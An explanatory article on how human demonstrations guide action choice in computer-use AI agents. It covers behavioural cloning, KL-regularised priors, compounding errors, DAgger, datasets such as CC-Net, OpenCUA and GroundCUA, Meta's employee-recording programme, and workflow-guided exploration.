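# Human demonstrations as a guide to action choice in tool-using AI agents

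## How an agent chooses an action and where human records enter

An AI agent for computer use carries out tasks in ordinary software, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or an email program, one action at a time. A person states the goal in plain language, and the agent decides at each step where to click, what to type or which program to call. Most of this software is made for people, who can record how they use it. A demonstration is a record of someone carrying out a task, including what was on the screen and what they did at each step. Developers can use demonstrations to limit which actions an agent chooses from, or to make it favour the actions people usually take.

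Researchers disagree about how much an agent should rely on human demonstrations. Some train agents on very large numbers of them. Others use a few as limits or hints, and still others let the agent learn mainly from its own attempts.

The idea of learning from human demonstrations is older than language models. In the mid-1980s software researchers began to work on programming by demonstration, in which a user performs a sequence of operations and the computer repeats it on new data. The macro recorder in an office program is the simplest form of this. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network that learned to drive a van from recordings of a human driver. ALVINN also exposed a lasting weakness of the method. Because a competent driver never strays far from the road, the recordings held no examples of how to get back to it.

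### The loop and the action space

A computer-use agent works in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for software developers, sets out five steps. The developer's program sends the task to the model, inspects the actions it returns, runs them in order, and sends back an image of the updated screen. The cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the same cycle and calls it the agent loop. In both cases the model has no direct connection to the computer, so it requests an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates, and separate software executes it.

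Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. At time t, the computer is in a state that includes every running process. The agent receives only a partial view of this state, the observation o, which is often a screenshot. The agent's policy, π(a | o, i, h), assigns a probability to each possible action a, given the observation, the instruction i and the history h of earlier steps. The agent draws an action from this policy, the action changes the state, and the agent receives a new observation. The whole sequence forms a trajectory. The agent needs the history because one screenshot rarely holds enough information. For example, an agent that is buying several items has to keep track of what is already in the basket.

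All the actions open to the agent at a given step make up its action space. Sager and colleagues distinguish four types of action:

- mouse, touch and keyboard input at screen coordinates;
- commands that address a button or text field by its identifier;
- ready-made commands for a particular job, such as sending an email;
- program code that the agent writes and runs.

Coordinates alone make the number of possible actions very large. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scales the screen to values from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. If these are whole numbers, a single left click has about a million possible targets, and a drag, which needs a start and an end, has about a trillion. Typed text has no natural upper bound. These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, since thousands of neighbouring points may lie on the same button, but the length of the tasks more than makes up for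 this. If only ten actions were sensible at each step, a task of 18 steps would still allow 10¹⁸ different sequences. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that needs 47 steps to install a desktop theme, which involves browsing a website, downloading a file, extracting it in a terminal and changing the system settings.

Addressing buttons by identifier shrinks the space of possible actions, but it depends on well-labelled interfaces, which many desktop programs lack. Letting the agent run code enlarges the space again. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes an agent that performs screen actions and direct system commands through a single command line, so at any step it can either click through a menu or run a script. A script may replace dozens of clicks, and it may be one that the people who normally do the task would never write.

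A space of this size is hard to search by trial and error. Sager and colleagues point out that in most computer environments, the agent receives a reward only when it completes the whole task, for example by submitting a flight booking with every detail correct. Random clicking will almost never get that far, which is the main practical reason for using human records.

### What a demonstration contains

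*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a recording becomes usable data. Annotators carried out 22,625 tasks on their own computers while a program captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the structured description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for accessibility software. One task can produce thousands of low-level events, so the researchers used rules to reduce them. They kept only the start and end of each mouse movement, merged consecutive key presses into text, and turned combinations such as Ctrl+C into single actions. The average task then has 18.6 steps, each pairing an action with the screen that preceded it.

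Wang and colleagues pair each click with a video frame from before the pointer began to move. In the last frame before a click, the pointer is often already on the button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

The finished record describes what people did using the same actions available to the agent: click at a position, write a text, press a key, scroll. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) presents an earlier system that adopted mouse and keyboard actions partly because this made human data simpler to use. Because the actions match, developers can compare how often people took a given action in a given situation with the probability the agent assigns to it.

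Tutorial videos hold less information, since they show the screen and include narration but have no log of clicks. Yu and colleagues use AI models to infer the missing actions from visible changes on the screen and from words such as "click" or "drag" in the narration. They acknowledge that the result may contain errors and may not match a real execution. Some demonstrations come from other agents rather than people. *UI-Mate* (2026) draws on human recordings of related tasks and on successful runs by a stronger agent. An agent's run can show that a method works, but it is not evidence of what people habitually do.

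### Four places where a demonstration can act

A demonstration can affect the set of permitted actions, the model's training data, the objective of further training, or the material the model reads while it works.

An action limit forbids every action unlike the demonstrated ones. Sager and colleagues cite a 2018 system by Liu and colleagues that used demonstrations to define the valid actions at each step, so that the agent would find rewards sooner. This method is called workflow-guided exploration. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar limit for the board game Diplomacy, searching only the 30 or so actions that a model of human play rated most likely. Such a limit greatly reduces the computation needed for the search, but the agent cannot choose an action outside it, however good that action may be.

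Developers can use demonstrations as training data for behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the demonstrator saw. Training adjusts the model to increase the sum of log π(a | o, i, h) over all recorded steps. This requires neither a reward nor a live environment. The model learns to match how often people took each action, so if they took an action nine times out of ten in a certain situation, a perfect clone gives it a probability of 90%, even if a better one was available.

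In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent tries actions, and those that lead to reward become more likely. Developers often combine the two methods, starting with cloning. According to Sager and colleagues, the 2022 system mentioned above succeeded on about 30% of its tasks after training on 2.4 million human actions, and on more than 95% after further training with reinforcement learning. The tasks came from MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web pages where developers can supply a reward for every task, but few real programs provide one.

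Human records can continue to exert influence during reinforcement learning through a KL penalty. This is a training cost that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, for instance a clone of human behaviour. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D(π‖p) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / p(a) )

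The sum runs over all actions. It is zero when π and p are identical, and large when π puts weight on actions that p makes very unlikely. Jacob and colleagues mention AlphaStar, which reached expert human level in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its developers penalised departures from a policy trained on supervised data, partly to help exploration. Researchers have also taken an interest in this penalty as a safety measure, although *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a problem with it when the reference policy is an imitator.

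Finally, developers can give the model a demonstration as an example. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the effect ends with the task. The system in *UI-Mate* divides a recording into subtasks and gives each a short goal and a criterion for completion. At every step the agent receives a summary of the completed, current and upcoming subtasks. The summary omits pixel coordinates, so the agent must find each target on the live screen and can adapt when the layout has changed. For repeatable tasks, Anthropic advises developers to include screenshots and tool calls from successful runs in the prompt. Ordinary users can now record demonstrations too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) announced a feature for teaching the browser agent a workflow by recording its steps, and Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported on a desktop version in which the user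 also narrates the task.

It is hard to tell how strongly an example like this influences the agent, because the weighting happens inside the model. With a KL penalty, the developer sets the strength as a number.

### The human prior formula

The human prior is the set of probabilities that human records give to each action before the agent's own estimate of what will work enters the calculation. Let p(a) be the human prior for action a, and v(a) the value that the agent expects from it. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

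Σ π(a) · v(a) − β · D(π‖p)

The first term is the expected value. The second is the KL penalty, and the positive number β sets its weight. The solution is

π\*(a) = p(a) · exp( v(a)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a) · exp(v(a)/β) over all actions and ensures that the probabilities add up to one. In words, the agent takes the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value.

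*DPDP* (2026) contains a short proof. Rearranging the solution gives v(a) = β · log( π\*(a)/p(a) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this for v(a) in the objective leaves

β · log Z − β · D(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy can do as well.

The result has a long history in control theory and reinforcement learning. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019), which traces the objective to work by Todorov in 2007, calls the reference a "default or habitual policy" that the agent shifts towards high-value actions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs in which p is the prior and the exponential factor acts as new evidence. In their account,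 β determines how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from the prior. With a very large β, the agent follows p. As β approaches zero, it settles on the highest-value action among those with nonzero probability under p. An action with p(a) = 0 keeps zero probability for every β, so for such actions the penalty amounts to an action limit.

The formula covers a single choice. In a task with many steps, v(a) has to include everything that follows from the action, which makes it far harder to estimate. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same formula to whole trajectories of language-model agents, with the total reward in place of v(a).

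Jacob and colleagues tested the approach with a clone of human players as the reference. In the version of Diplomacy without negotiation, the clone predicted human moves well but played weakly, while search without a penalty played strongly but predicted human moves poorly. With a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for departing from the clone, their program predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone and achieved 1.4 times its score. With a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty. The setting may partly explain this gain, since the opponents were copies of the human clone and Diplomacy favours players who anticipate others correctly. An agent using office software gains no comparable advantage from behaving as others do.

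### An expense claim

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim and can do it in three ways. The company's records show that people fill in the form 90% of the time, import last month's report and edit it 9% of the time, and use a script to write the entry to the database 1% of the time. The agent estimates the value of these options at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, perhaps because the script is fast and makes no typing errors. The table gives the resulting probabilities. In the last column, an action limit also rules out any action that people take less than 5% of the time.

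| Action | Human prior | Agent's value | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.05 with 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | 90% | 0.6 | 85% | 3% | 15% |
| Import last month's report | 9% | 0.8 | 13% | 14% | 85% |
| Write to the database by script | 1% | 1.0 | 2% | 84% | 0% |

In the human records, the form is 90 times as likely as the script. The script's value is 0.4 higher, which multiplies its odds relative to the form by exp(0.4/β). At β = 0.5 this factor is about 2.2, far too small to offset the form's lead. At β = 0.05 it is almost 3,000, which makes the script about 33 times as likely as the form. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.09. Under the action limit, the script's value has no effect, so raising it from 1.0 to 100 would not change the last column.

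Which setting is better depends on whether the agent's estimates are correct. If they are, the agent obtains an average value of about 0.96 at β = 0.05 and 0.63 at β = 0.5. But suppose the script skips an approval check and its true value is 0.2. Acting on its mistaken estimate, the agent obtains about 0.29 at β = 0.05 and 0.62 at β = 0.5. Raising β therefore reduces the effect of the agent's errors in judgement, but it also makes the agent follow human habits more closely, including poor ones.

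The records alone cannot settle the matter, because they show how often people choose an action but not why. The 1% figure would be the same whether people avoid the script because it is dangerous, because they lack access to the database, or because they cannot program.

### Model-driven selection

An agent can also choose its actions from its general training and its own attempts, without records of people doing the task. This is model-driven selection, though it still depends indirectly on people, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including web pages and program code. Their initial predictions therefore reflect how people use software. Sager and colleagues note that GPT-4, given only a prompt, could fill in forms and follow links on websites. Korbak and colleagues treat the pretrained language model as the prior in the formula above.

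Lv and colleagues generate practice tasks automatically from documents about the software and from the model's own attempts. They then train the agent by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty against a reference policy. But they start from general vision-language models such as Qwen3.5-9B, which retain what they learned in earlier training. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of that earlier training data was recorded computer use. Wang and colleagues observe that the developers of the most capable systems keep their training data closed, so an agent may have learned from human demonstrations even if its final training stage included none.

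## The case for training agents on large records of human computer use

Every day, millions of people use computers for tasks they already know how to do, such as filing an expense claim or merging two spreadsheets. Developers who favour training on large numbers of demonstrations argue that agents mainly lack examples of such work, and that the remedy is to record people doing it. Language models learned to write from an enormous stock of published text, but almost nobody publishes a log of their own clicks and keystrokes. A model may therefore have been trained on a program's manual but on no record of anyone using the program.

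DeepMind's *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* found that performance rose reliably with the amount of human data, and pointed out that people use digital devices for billions of hours every day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has put more weight on who provides the data. According to eWeek's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs*, he told staff that AI "learns from watching really smart people do things" and that elite engineers make better subjects than outside contractors. In Geo News' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that to build agents for everyday tasks on computers, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them".

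### The cloning loss

Behavioural cloning minimises this loss:

L(θ) = − (1/N) · Σ log π_θ(a | o, i, h)

θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and the sum runs over the N recorded steps. At each step, a is the action the person took, and o, i and h are the screen, the instruction and the history. A step adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the person's action a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 1%. Training therefore adjusts the model most at steps where it gave the person's action a low probability.

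The loss weights every step equally. A wrong prediction about which of two equivalent menus the person opened can add as much to the loss as a wrong prediction about the amount of a payment. The average loss also covers only screens that people reached, and an agent working alone will eventually reach others.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent trained to imitate human demonstrations chooses a wrong action at 1% of steps, and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 100 steps, the chance is 37%. For 90% of 50-step runs to be free of errors, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per step.

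This calculation is too pessimistic in that many software errors do little harm. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again. But errors are rarely independent, which makes the calculation too optimistic in another way. A wrong click may bring up a dialog box that no demonstrator opened, and the agent's error rate there is probably well above 1%. Pomerleau addressed this problem in ALVINN, a 1988 driving network, by shifting the recorded road images sideways by computer and calculating the steering correction for each. Desktop software has no such simple geometry, so developers cannot easily calculate how an agent should recover from an unfamiliar screen.

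Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the worst case in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let a task have T steps, each of which can cost at most 1, and let ε be the clone's average error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T² · ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of later steps that an error can spoil. For 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 25, half the maximum possible cost. A clone reaches this bound if it makes all its errors on the first step, gets that step wrong half the time, and never recovers.

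If the errors are spread evenly, the result is milder but still grows with the square of the task's length. The agent has at most an ε chance of going astray at step t, which would put T − t + 1 steps at risk, including step t. Summing over all steps gives at most ε · T(T + 1)/2 spoiled steps, or about 13 in a task of 50 steps and about 50 in a task of 100.

### Asking the expert for corrections

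More recordings of the same kind reduce ε, but they still show only the situations that experts get into. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples with a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
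2. Let the policy attempt the task, and log the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The bound then becomes roughly u · T · ε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always undo a wrong click in two steps, u is about 2, and the bound in the example of 50 steps and a 1% error rate falls from 25 to 1. But for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of cloning.

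In the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human player as the expert, a policy trained on ordinary laps kept falling off the track even with more laps of training data. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

DAgger is laborious for computer use because someone has to look at thousands of screens from the agent's failed attempts and choose the next action for each, often without having followed the task from the start. Logs of ordinary work cannot replace these corrections, since the worker never sees the agent's mistakes. But the logs do contain people's own mistakes and the steps they took to fix them, if developers leave these in the data.

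### When cloning alone is enough

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra judged cloning more favourably in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how much error remains after training on n complete demonstrations, measuring it over whole runs.

A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the developer must choose among M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction q of all runs. The chance that n demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). With M candidates, the chance that any equally bad or worse one survives is at most M · exp(−qn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for q gives

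q = log(M/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, q is about 1.7%. If a task either succeeds or fails, the clone fails at most 1.7 percentage points more often than the expert. The formula does not include task length, so this limit is the same for a task of 10 steps or 500.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound. Each demonstration of a longer task contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step is lower for a given n. If q is spread evenly over T steps, ε = q/T and T² · ε becomes T · q. The loss then grows in proportion to the length of the task, even when a mistake at any step can cause a large loss.

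Foster and colleagues' result covers policies that assign probabilities to actions, as long as training uses the logarithmic loss given above. The policy must apply one rule throughout the task, because a separate rule for each step would make log M grow with T. One of the candidate policies must also reproduce the expert's behaviour from what the agent can see, which is impossible when people act for reasons that do not appear on the screen. If the expert's choices vary at random, the error generally shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

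Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidates, having an expert answer questions during training cannot improve the worst case. This supports the view that a large enough set of plain recordings can be sufficient. The number needed depends on log M, which is far larger for a neural network than for a million candidates.

### From World of Bits to CC-Net

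Early experiments used very few recordings. In 2017 Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues introduced a set of small web tasks in *World of Bits*, with 17 hours of human demonstrations. Policies trained on these by cloning alone solved only 5% more tasks than a policy that acted at random. Adding reinforcement learning did not produce high scores either. Later researchers tried to make the problem easier instead, for example by letting the agent address page elements directly or by restricting the actions it could explore.

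In 2022 DeepMind returned to the original combination with far more data. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* reports that 77 people recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks from MiniWoB++, the successor to the World of Bits tasks, or about 23,000 demonstrations per task. The recording took about 6,300 hours, an average of roughly 80 hours per person and nine seconds per demonstration. The researchers recruited participants through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them by the hour. They discarded the roughly 5% of recordings that ended in failure and cut periods of inactivity from the rest.

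The CC-Net agent received a 165-by-220-pixel image of the page and a text description of its elements. It chose among ten types of action, with cursor positions on a 51-by-51 grid. Training combined cloning and reinforcement learning from the start, with equal weight on their losses. The original paper describes this joint training and counts 2.4 million whole demonstrations, whereas the survey by Sager and colleagues presents reinforcement learning as a later stage and 2.4 million as the number of actions.

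Averaged over all tasks, CC-Net scored as well as the human participants. Training with cloning alone or reinforcement learning alone gave much lower averages. The scores for individual tasks show how well cloning worked without reinforcement learning. A score of 1 means success every time.

| Task | People | CC-Net | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a single button | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
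| Click a named link | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Choose a date in a calendar | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Log in with a name and password | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Find and delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Cloning alone was enough for a single click but failed completely on the longer forms. This fits the account of compounding errors, although the longer tasks also require more reading. Reinforcement learning alone rarely finds a reward in such tasks, and flight booking has over 1.9 billion possible variants. Training on the human records brought the agent close enough to success to earn rewards, and reinforcement learning could then correct its remaining errors.

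The network needed a lot of data. With a thousandth of the recordings, about six hours, it overfitted. It memorized individual examples and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Performance kept improving as data was added, up to the full dataset. The researchers argued that collecting a large dataset is a one-time cost, and that experiments with more data-efficient methods can quickly become more expensive. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, 6,300 hours of recording would cost about $95,000.

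The agent could normally insert the text that a form required with a single command. When the researchers removed this option, the agent highlighted the words in the instructions and dragged them into the form, a technique it had learned from the human recordings.

CC-Net is strong evidence for combining human records with rewards, but much weaker evidence for relying on the records alone. The researchers could do only one training run for each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The tasks were also unusually tidy. They included a text description of page elements, which many desktop programs don't provide, and performance fell by 75% without it. Unlike the models that developers start from today, CC-Net had no general language training.

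### AgentNet and GroundCUA

By 2025 researchers could record people working in full desktop programs and use the recordings to train models already able to process language and images. AgentNet, the dataset Wang and colleagues released with *OpenCUA*, contains 22,625 tasks. CC-Net was trained on more than a hundred times as many demonstrations, but AgentNet's tasks are much longer and involve more than 200 applications and websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu.

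Wang and colleagues tested their models on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of several hundred tasks in real desktop programs. Their model with 32 billion parameters completed 34.8% of the tasks, and a later version with 72 billion completed 45.0%. The general models they started from completed only a few per cent. Companies have since released agents that score far higher, but the improvement over the starting models shows how much this kind of training can achieve.

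Training on pairs of screens and actions alone, however, gave poor results, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write out the reasoning for each step. The model also compared the screens before and after each action and marked the steps that were mistaken or redundant. The researchers excluded these steps from the actions to imitate but kept the recoveries that followed, so the agent could learn to recover from mistakes without imitating them. These recoveries supply some of the corrections that DAgger would obtain from an expert. Because the reasoning is the model's guess at what the person was thinking, the result does not measure the value of human records alone.

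GroundCUA uses demonstrations for a narrower purpose: to improve grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that a description such as "the bold button" refers to. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Aarash Feizi, Shravan Nayak and colleagues (2025) recorded people carrying out tasks in 87 desktop applications. They selected about 56,000 screenshots from the recordings, and annotators marked every visible element in them, more than 3.5 million in total.

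The researchers turned these annotations into about 700,000 training examples. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on these examples achieved the best results for their size on five grounding benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training data of the previous leading approach. When OpenAI's o3 model planned the steps and the smaller GroundCUA model located the targets, the pair completed about half of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

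An agent can learn from GroundCUA's annotations where the bold button is, but not when a person would press it. A large human dataset can therefore improve an agent without teaching it which actions people are likely to take. GroundCUA supports the claim that agents lack examples of how software looks, but has less bearing on whether they should choose actions as people do.

The number of recordings needed also depends heavily on the starting model: PC Agent-E, another system from 2025, began with only 312 human trajectories.

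### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Hiring people to perform tasks while being recorded is expensive, and invented tasks may differ from real work. A large employer can more cheaply record the work its own staff do every day. In April 2026 Meta told employees that it was installing a tool for this purpose, the Model Capability Initiative, on computers in the United States.

Geo News, drawing on memos seen by Reuters, reported that the tool would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. According to one memo, Meta's models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". Stone said that Meta would use the data only to train models, with safeguards for sensitive content.

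Employees could not opt out at first. They worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and that it collected more than Meta had first described. The collection would also include data from outside the United States, which could put Meta in conflict with European privacy law.

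*Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026), by Katie Paul of Reuters, describes concessions Meta offered on 2 June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions. Meta had also reduced the tool's drain on laptop batteries, after complaints that its heavy data consumption made home internet usage spike. By then more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The number later passed 1,800, and Business Standard quotes their demand that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

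Three weeks later, Meta said it would pause the collection while it investigated a security problem. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters on 22 June that an employee had filed a high-priority incident report because everyone at Meta could access the collected data. The exposed material included private conversations, full prompts and transcriptions, and information about staff performance. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. Reuters had reported in May that the company was storing the data unencrypted.

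Accounts of what Meta did with the data differ. In July, ICT Business' *Zuckerberg Not Satisfied with Current AI Gains* quoted the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, as saying that a review had found no employee data in AI training and that the tool would return for those who opted in. In mid-September, with the programme still suspended, Business Standard wrote that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether any of it went into a model. Bosworth's statement is more specific, but it is the company's own account. Nobody has publicly identified a model trained on the data, so the programme offers no evidence on whether employee logs make agents better.

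Keystroke logs are hard to collect safely because the details that make them useful to an agent also make them sensitive. Developers could delete typed characters and keep only key combinations such as Ctrl+C, which would protect most passwords and messages. But the agent could then no longer learn what people write in a form or a search box. Screen snapshots would need separate filtering, since they can show sensitive information that the user never typed, such as a medical record.

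Voluntary participation would answer part of the objection, but it would limit the data. The records would come only from people who are comfortable with being watched, and perhaps only from their less sensitive work, so a human prior built from these records would describe the habits of that group.

### Inferring actions from public videos

Supporters of training at scale can reply that much of the data is already public. People have uploaded a vast number of screen recordings that explain how to use software, and a model can try to reconstruct the clicks and keystrokes that the recordings don't log. Yu and colleagues use general AI models for this, whereas Chan Hee Song, Yiwen Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, trained a specialised one.

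Their method rests on an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that led from one screen to the next. In symbols, it learns

p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where oₜ is the screen before the action and oₜ₊₁ the screen after it. An agent has a harder problem, because it must choose an action before it can see the result. If a menu is closed in one frame and open in the next, the person almost certainly clicked on it, whatever the goal was. The process has four steps:

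1. **Collecting examples with known actions.** A program interacts with web pages automatically and saves the screen before and after each action. The researchers gathered about 500,000 such transitions and added about 130,000 from Mind2Web, an earlier dataset of human web use.
2. **Training the inverse model.** From each pair of screens, the model learns to predict the type of action. Where relevant, it also predicts the position on the screen and the text that the person typed.
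3. **Finding suitable videos.** The researchers search YouTube for tutorials on dozens of applications. An AI model then removes segments that do not show a clean view of the screen, such as a presenter talking to the camera.
4. **Labelling the videos.** The inverse model examines successive frames and assigns an action to each change. The labelled steps, joined together, form a demonstration.

This method produced more than 53,000 demonstrations, over twice as many as AgentNet contains, without anyone recording a new task. On web test data, the inverse model identified the right action about nine times out of ten. At that rate, a 20-step demonstration contains about two wrong labels, and an agent trained to imitate it will learn from those as readily as from the correct ones.

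Song and colleagues then trained agents on the demonstrations and tested the agents on OSWorld-Verified. The success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with little ability to use a computer, rose from 1.9% to 13.0%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which its developers had already trained for computer use, improved from 27.3% to 31.1%. Including some of the demonstrations as examples in the prompts of stronger models raised their success rates by roughly two to three percentage points. Reconstructed demonstrations thus have some value despite their errors, and in these tests they gave the largest improvement to the model with the least computer-use ability.

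Videos reduce the problem of consent because their makers chose what to show and could hide private information, though they did not necessarily agree to have their work used to train AI. Tutorials are a biased sample of human behaviour. A presenter usually demonstrates a tidy, recommended method, and may have rehearsed it, whereas a work log shows what people do when they are in a hurry. Tutorials may therefore be a good source of correct procedures but a poor guide to how often people choose each action.

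A more basic limit is that the inverse model in *Watch and Learn* can label clicks, scrolling, typing, cursor movements and waiting, but not keyboard shortcuts. In many programs, pressing Ctrl+C changes nothing visible, so the frames before and after look the same and the best available label is "wait". When the presenter then presses Ctrl+V, text appears as if someone had typed it. An agent trained on these labels would learn to type out a paragraph that the presenter had copied and pasted. A keystroke log would have recorded both shortcuts, and shortcuts were one of the two weaknesses Meta gave as its reason for recording employees.

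## The case for using demonstrations as limits or hints

An agent that learns to reproduce recorded actions also learns whatever is accidental or wrong in the record. Some researchers therefore use demonstrations only to show the agent where to look, and let the agent decide what to do there. For example, if a recording shows someone changing a page margin through the Layout menu, the useful information is that the setting is in that menu. An agent working on a different document has no use for the pointer's position, the file name or the new margin width.

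When demonstrations serve as limits or hints, a few may be enough, because the agent does not have to learn the whole task from them. An error in a demonstration should also do less harm, as long as the agent notices that the example does not match what is on the screen. However, the agent must work out the rest of the task itself. Early systems did this by trial and error, while current ones rely mostly on the model's general training.

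### From a recording to a set of permitted actions

Workflow-guided exploration, the action-limiting method mentioned earlier, was an early attempt to put this view into practice. Liu, Guu and colleagues developed it in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) for small web tasks in which the agent earns a reward only at the end. The usual remedy for such rare rewards, cloning followed by reinforcement learning, worked poorly with few recordings because the clone tended to memorize the recorded pages. Liu and colleagues used the demonstrations only to narrow down what the agent tried, and never trained its main network on them.

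Their example is a recording of someone forwarding an email. The system turns it into a sequence of steps, which they call a workflow:

1. Click an email title.
2. Click a "Forward" button.
3. Type an email address into a text box.
4. Click a "Send" button.

The workflow does not specify which email to click or which address to type, so it also applies to an inbox with other messages. Each step stands for a set of similar actions. The agent may try any action in the set but none outside it.

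The system builds these sets automatically by listing every description of each recorded action that it can form from a small vocabulary. A description can refer to an element's text, to its HTML tag (the code that marks it as an image or a button, for example), or to its position near another element or in the same row. If the person clicked on Bob's email, one description is "an element near the text 'Bob'", which is too narrow because the next task may concern an email from Alice. Another is "any element with the tag div", which is too broad because web pages use that tag for many kinds of content. A description can also refer to the goal, as in "the element whose text is the sender named in the task", which also works for other senders.

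A workflow takes one description for each step, so if ten descriptions fit each action, a recording of four actions yields 10,000 workflows. The system also adds shortcuts that skip a step, in case the person clicked somewhere by accident.

### Learning which sets lead to reward

At first the system has no way to tell a useful description from a useless one. It gives each description z a score ψ, separately for each step of each demonstration, and chooses among them with probability

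P(z) = exp(ψ_z) / Σ exp(ψ)

It then picks an action at random from the set that the description permits. After each attempt, reinforcement learning changes the score of z in proportion to

(G − b) · ( P(z | a) − P(z) )

Here G is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline, roughly the system's learned estimate of the reward at that point. P(z | a) is the probability that the agent's action a came from description z.

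Suppose three descriptions of the click on "Forward" have equal scores and permit 1, 4 and 20 actions. All three sets include the right click, so the descriptions would produce it with probabilities of 100%, 25% and 5%. If the agent does click the button, the probability that it used the narrowest description rises from 33% to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.05), or 77%. When the attempt succeeds, that description's score rises and the other two fall. A narrow but wrong description, such as "near the text 'Bob'" when the task concerns Alice, leads to failures, so its score falls. Over many attempts, the system comes to favour the narrowest descriptions that still work when the details of the task change.

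Narrowing the choice matters most in long tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on an airline's flight search form that has more than 200 page elements and takes at least 11 actions to complete. A random agent's chance of earning any reward there is below 1 in 10²⁰. If a workflow left three possible actions at each of the 11 steps, the chance of choosing correctly every time would be 1 in 3¹¹, or about 1 in 177,000, and a computer can make that many attempts.

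### Why the successes train a second network

The part of the system that chooses workflows bases its choice only on the demonstration and the step number, not on the page. This was deliberate, since a policy with so few parameters learns quickly and cannot memorize pages. But it also cannot respond when a form appears in a different layout, and its vocabulary cannot express "the box labelled with a synonym of this word".

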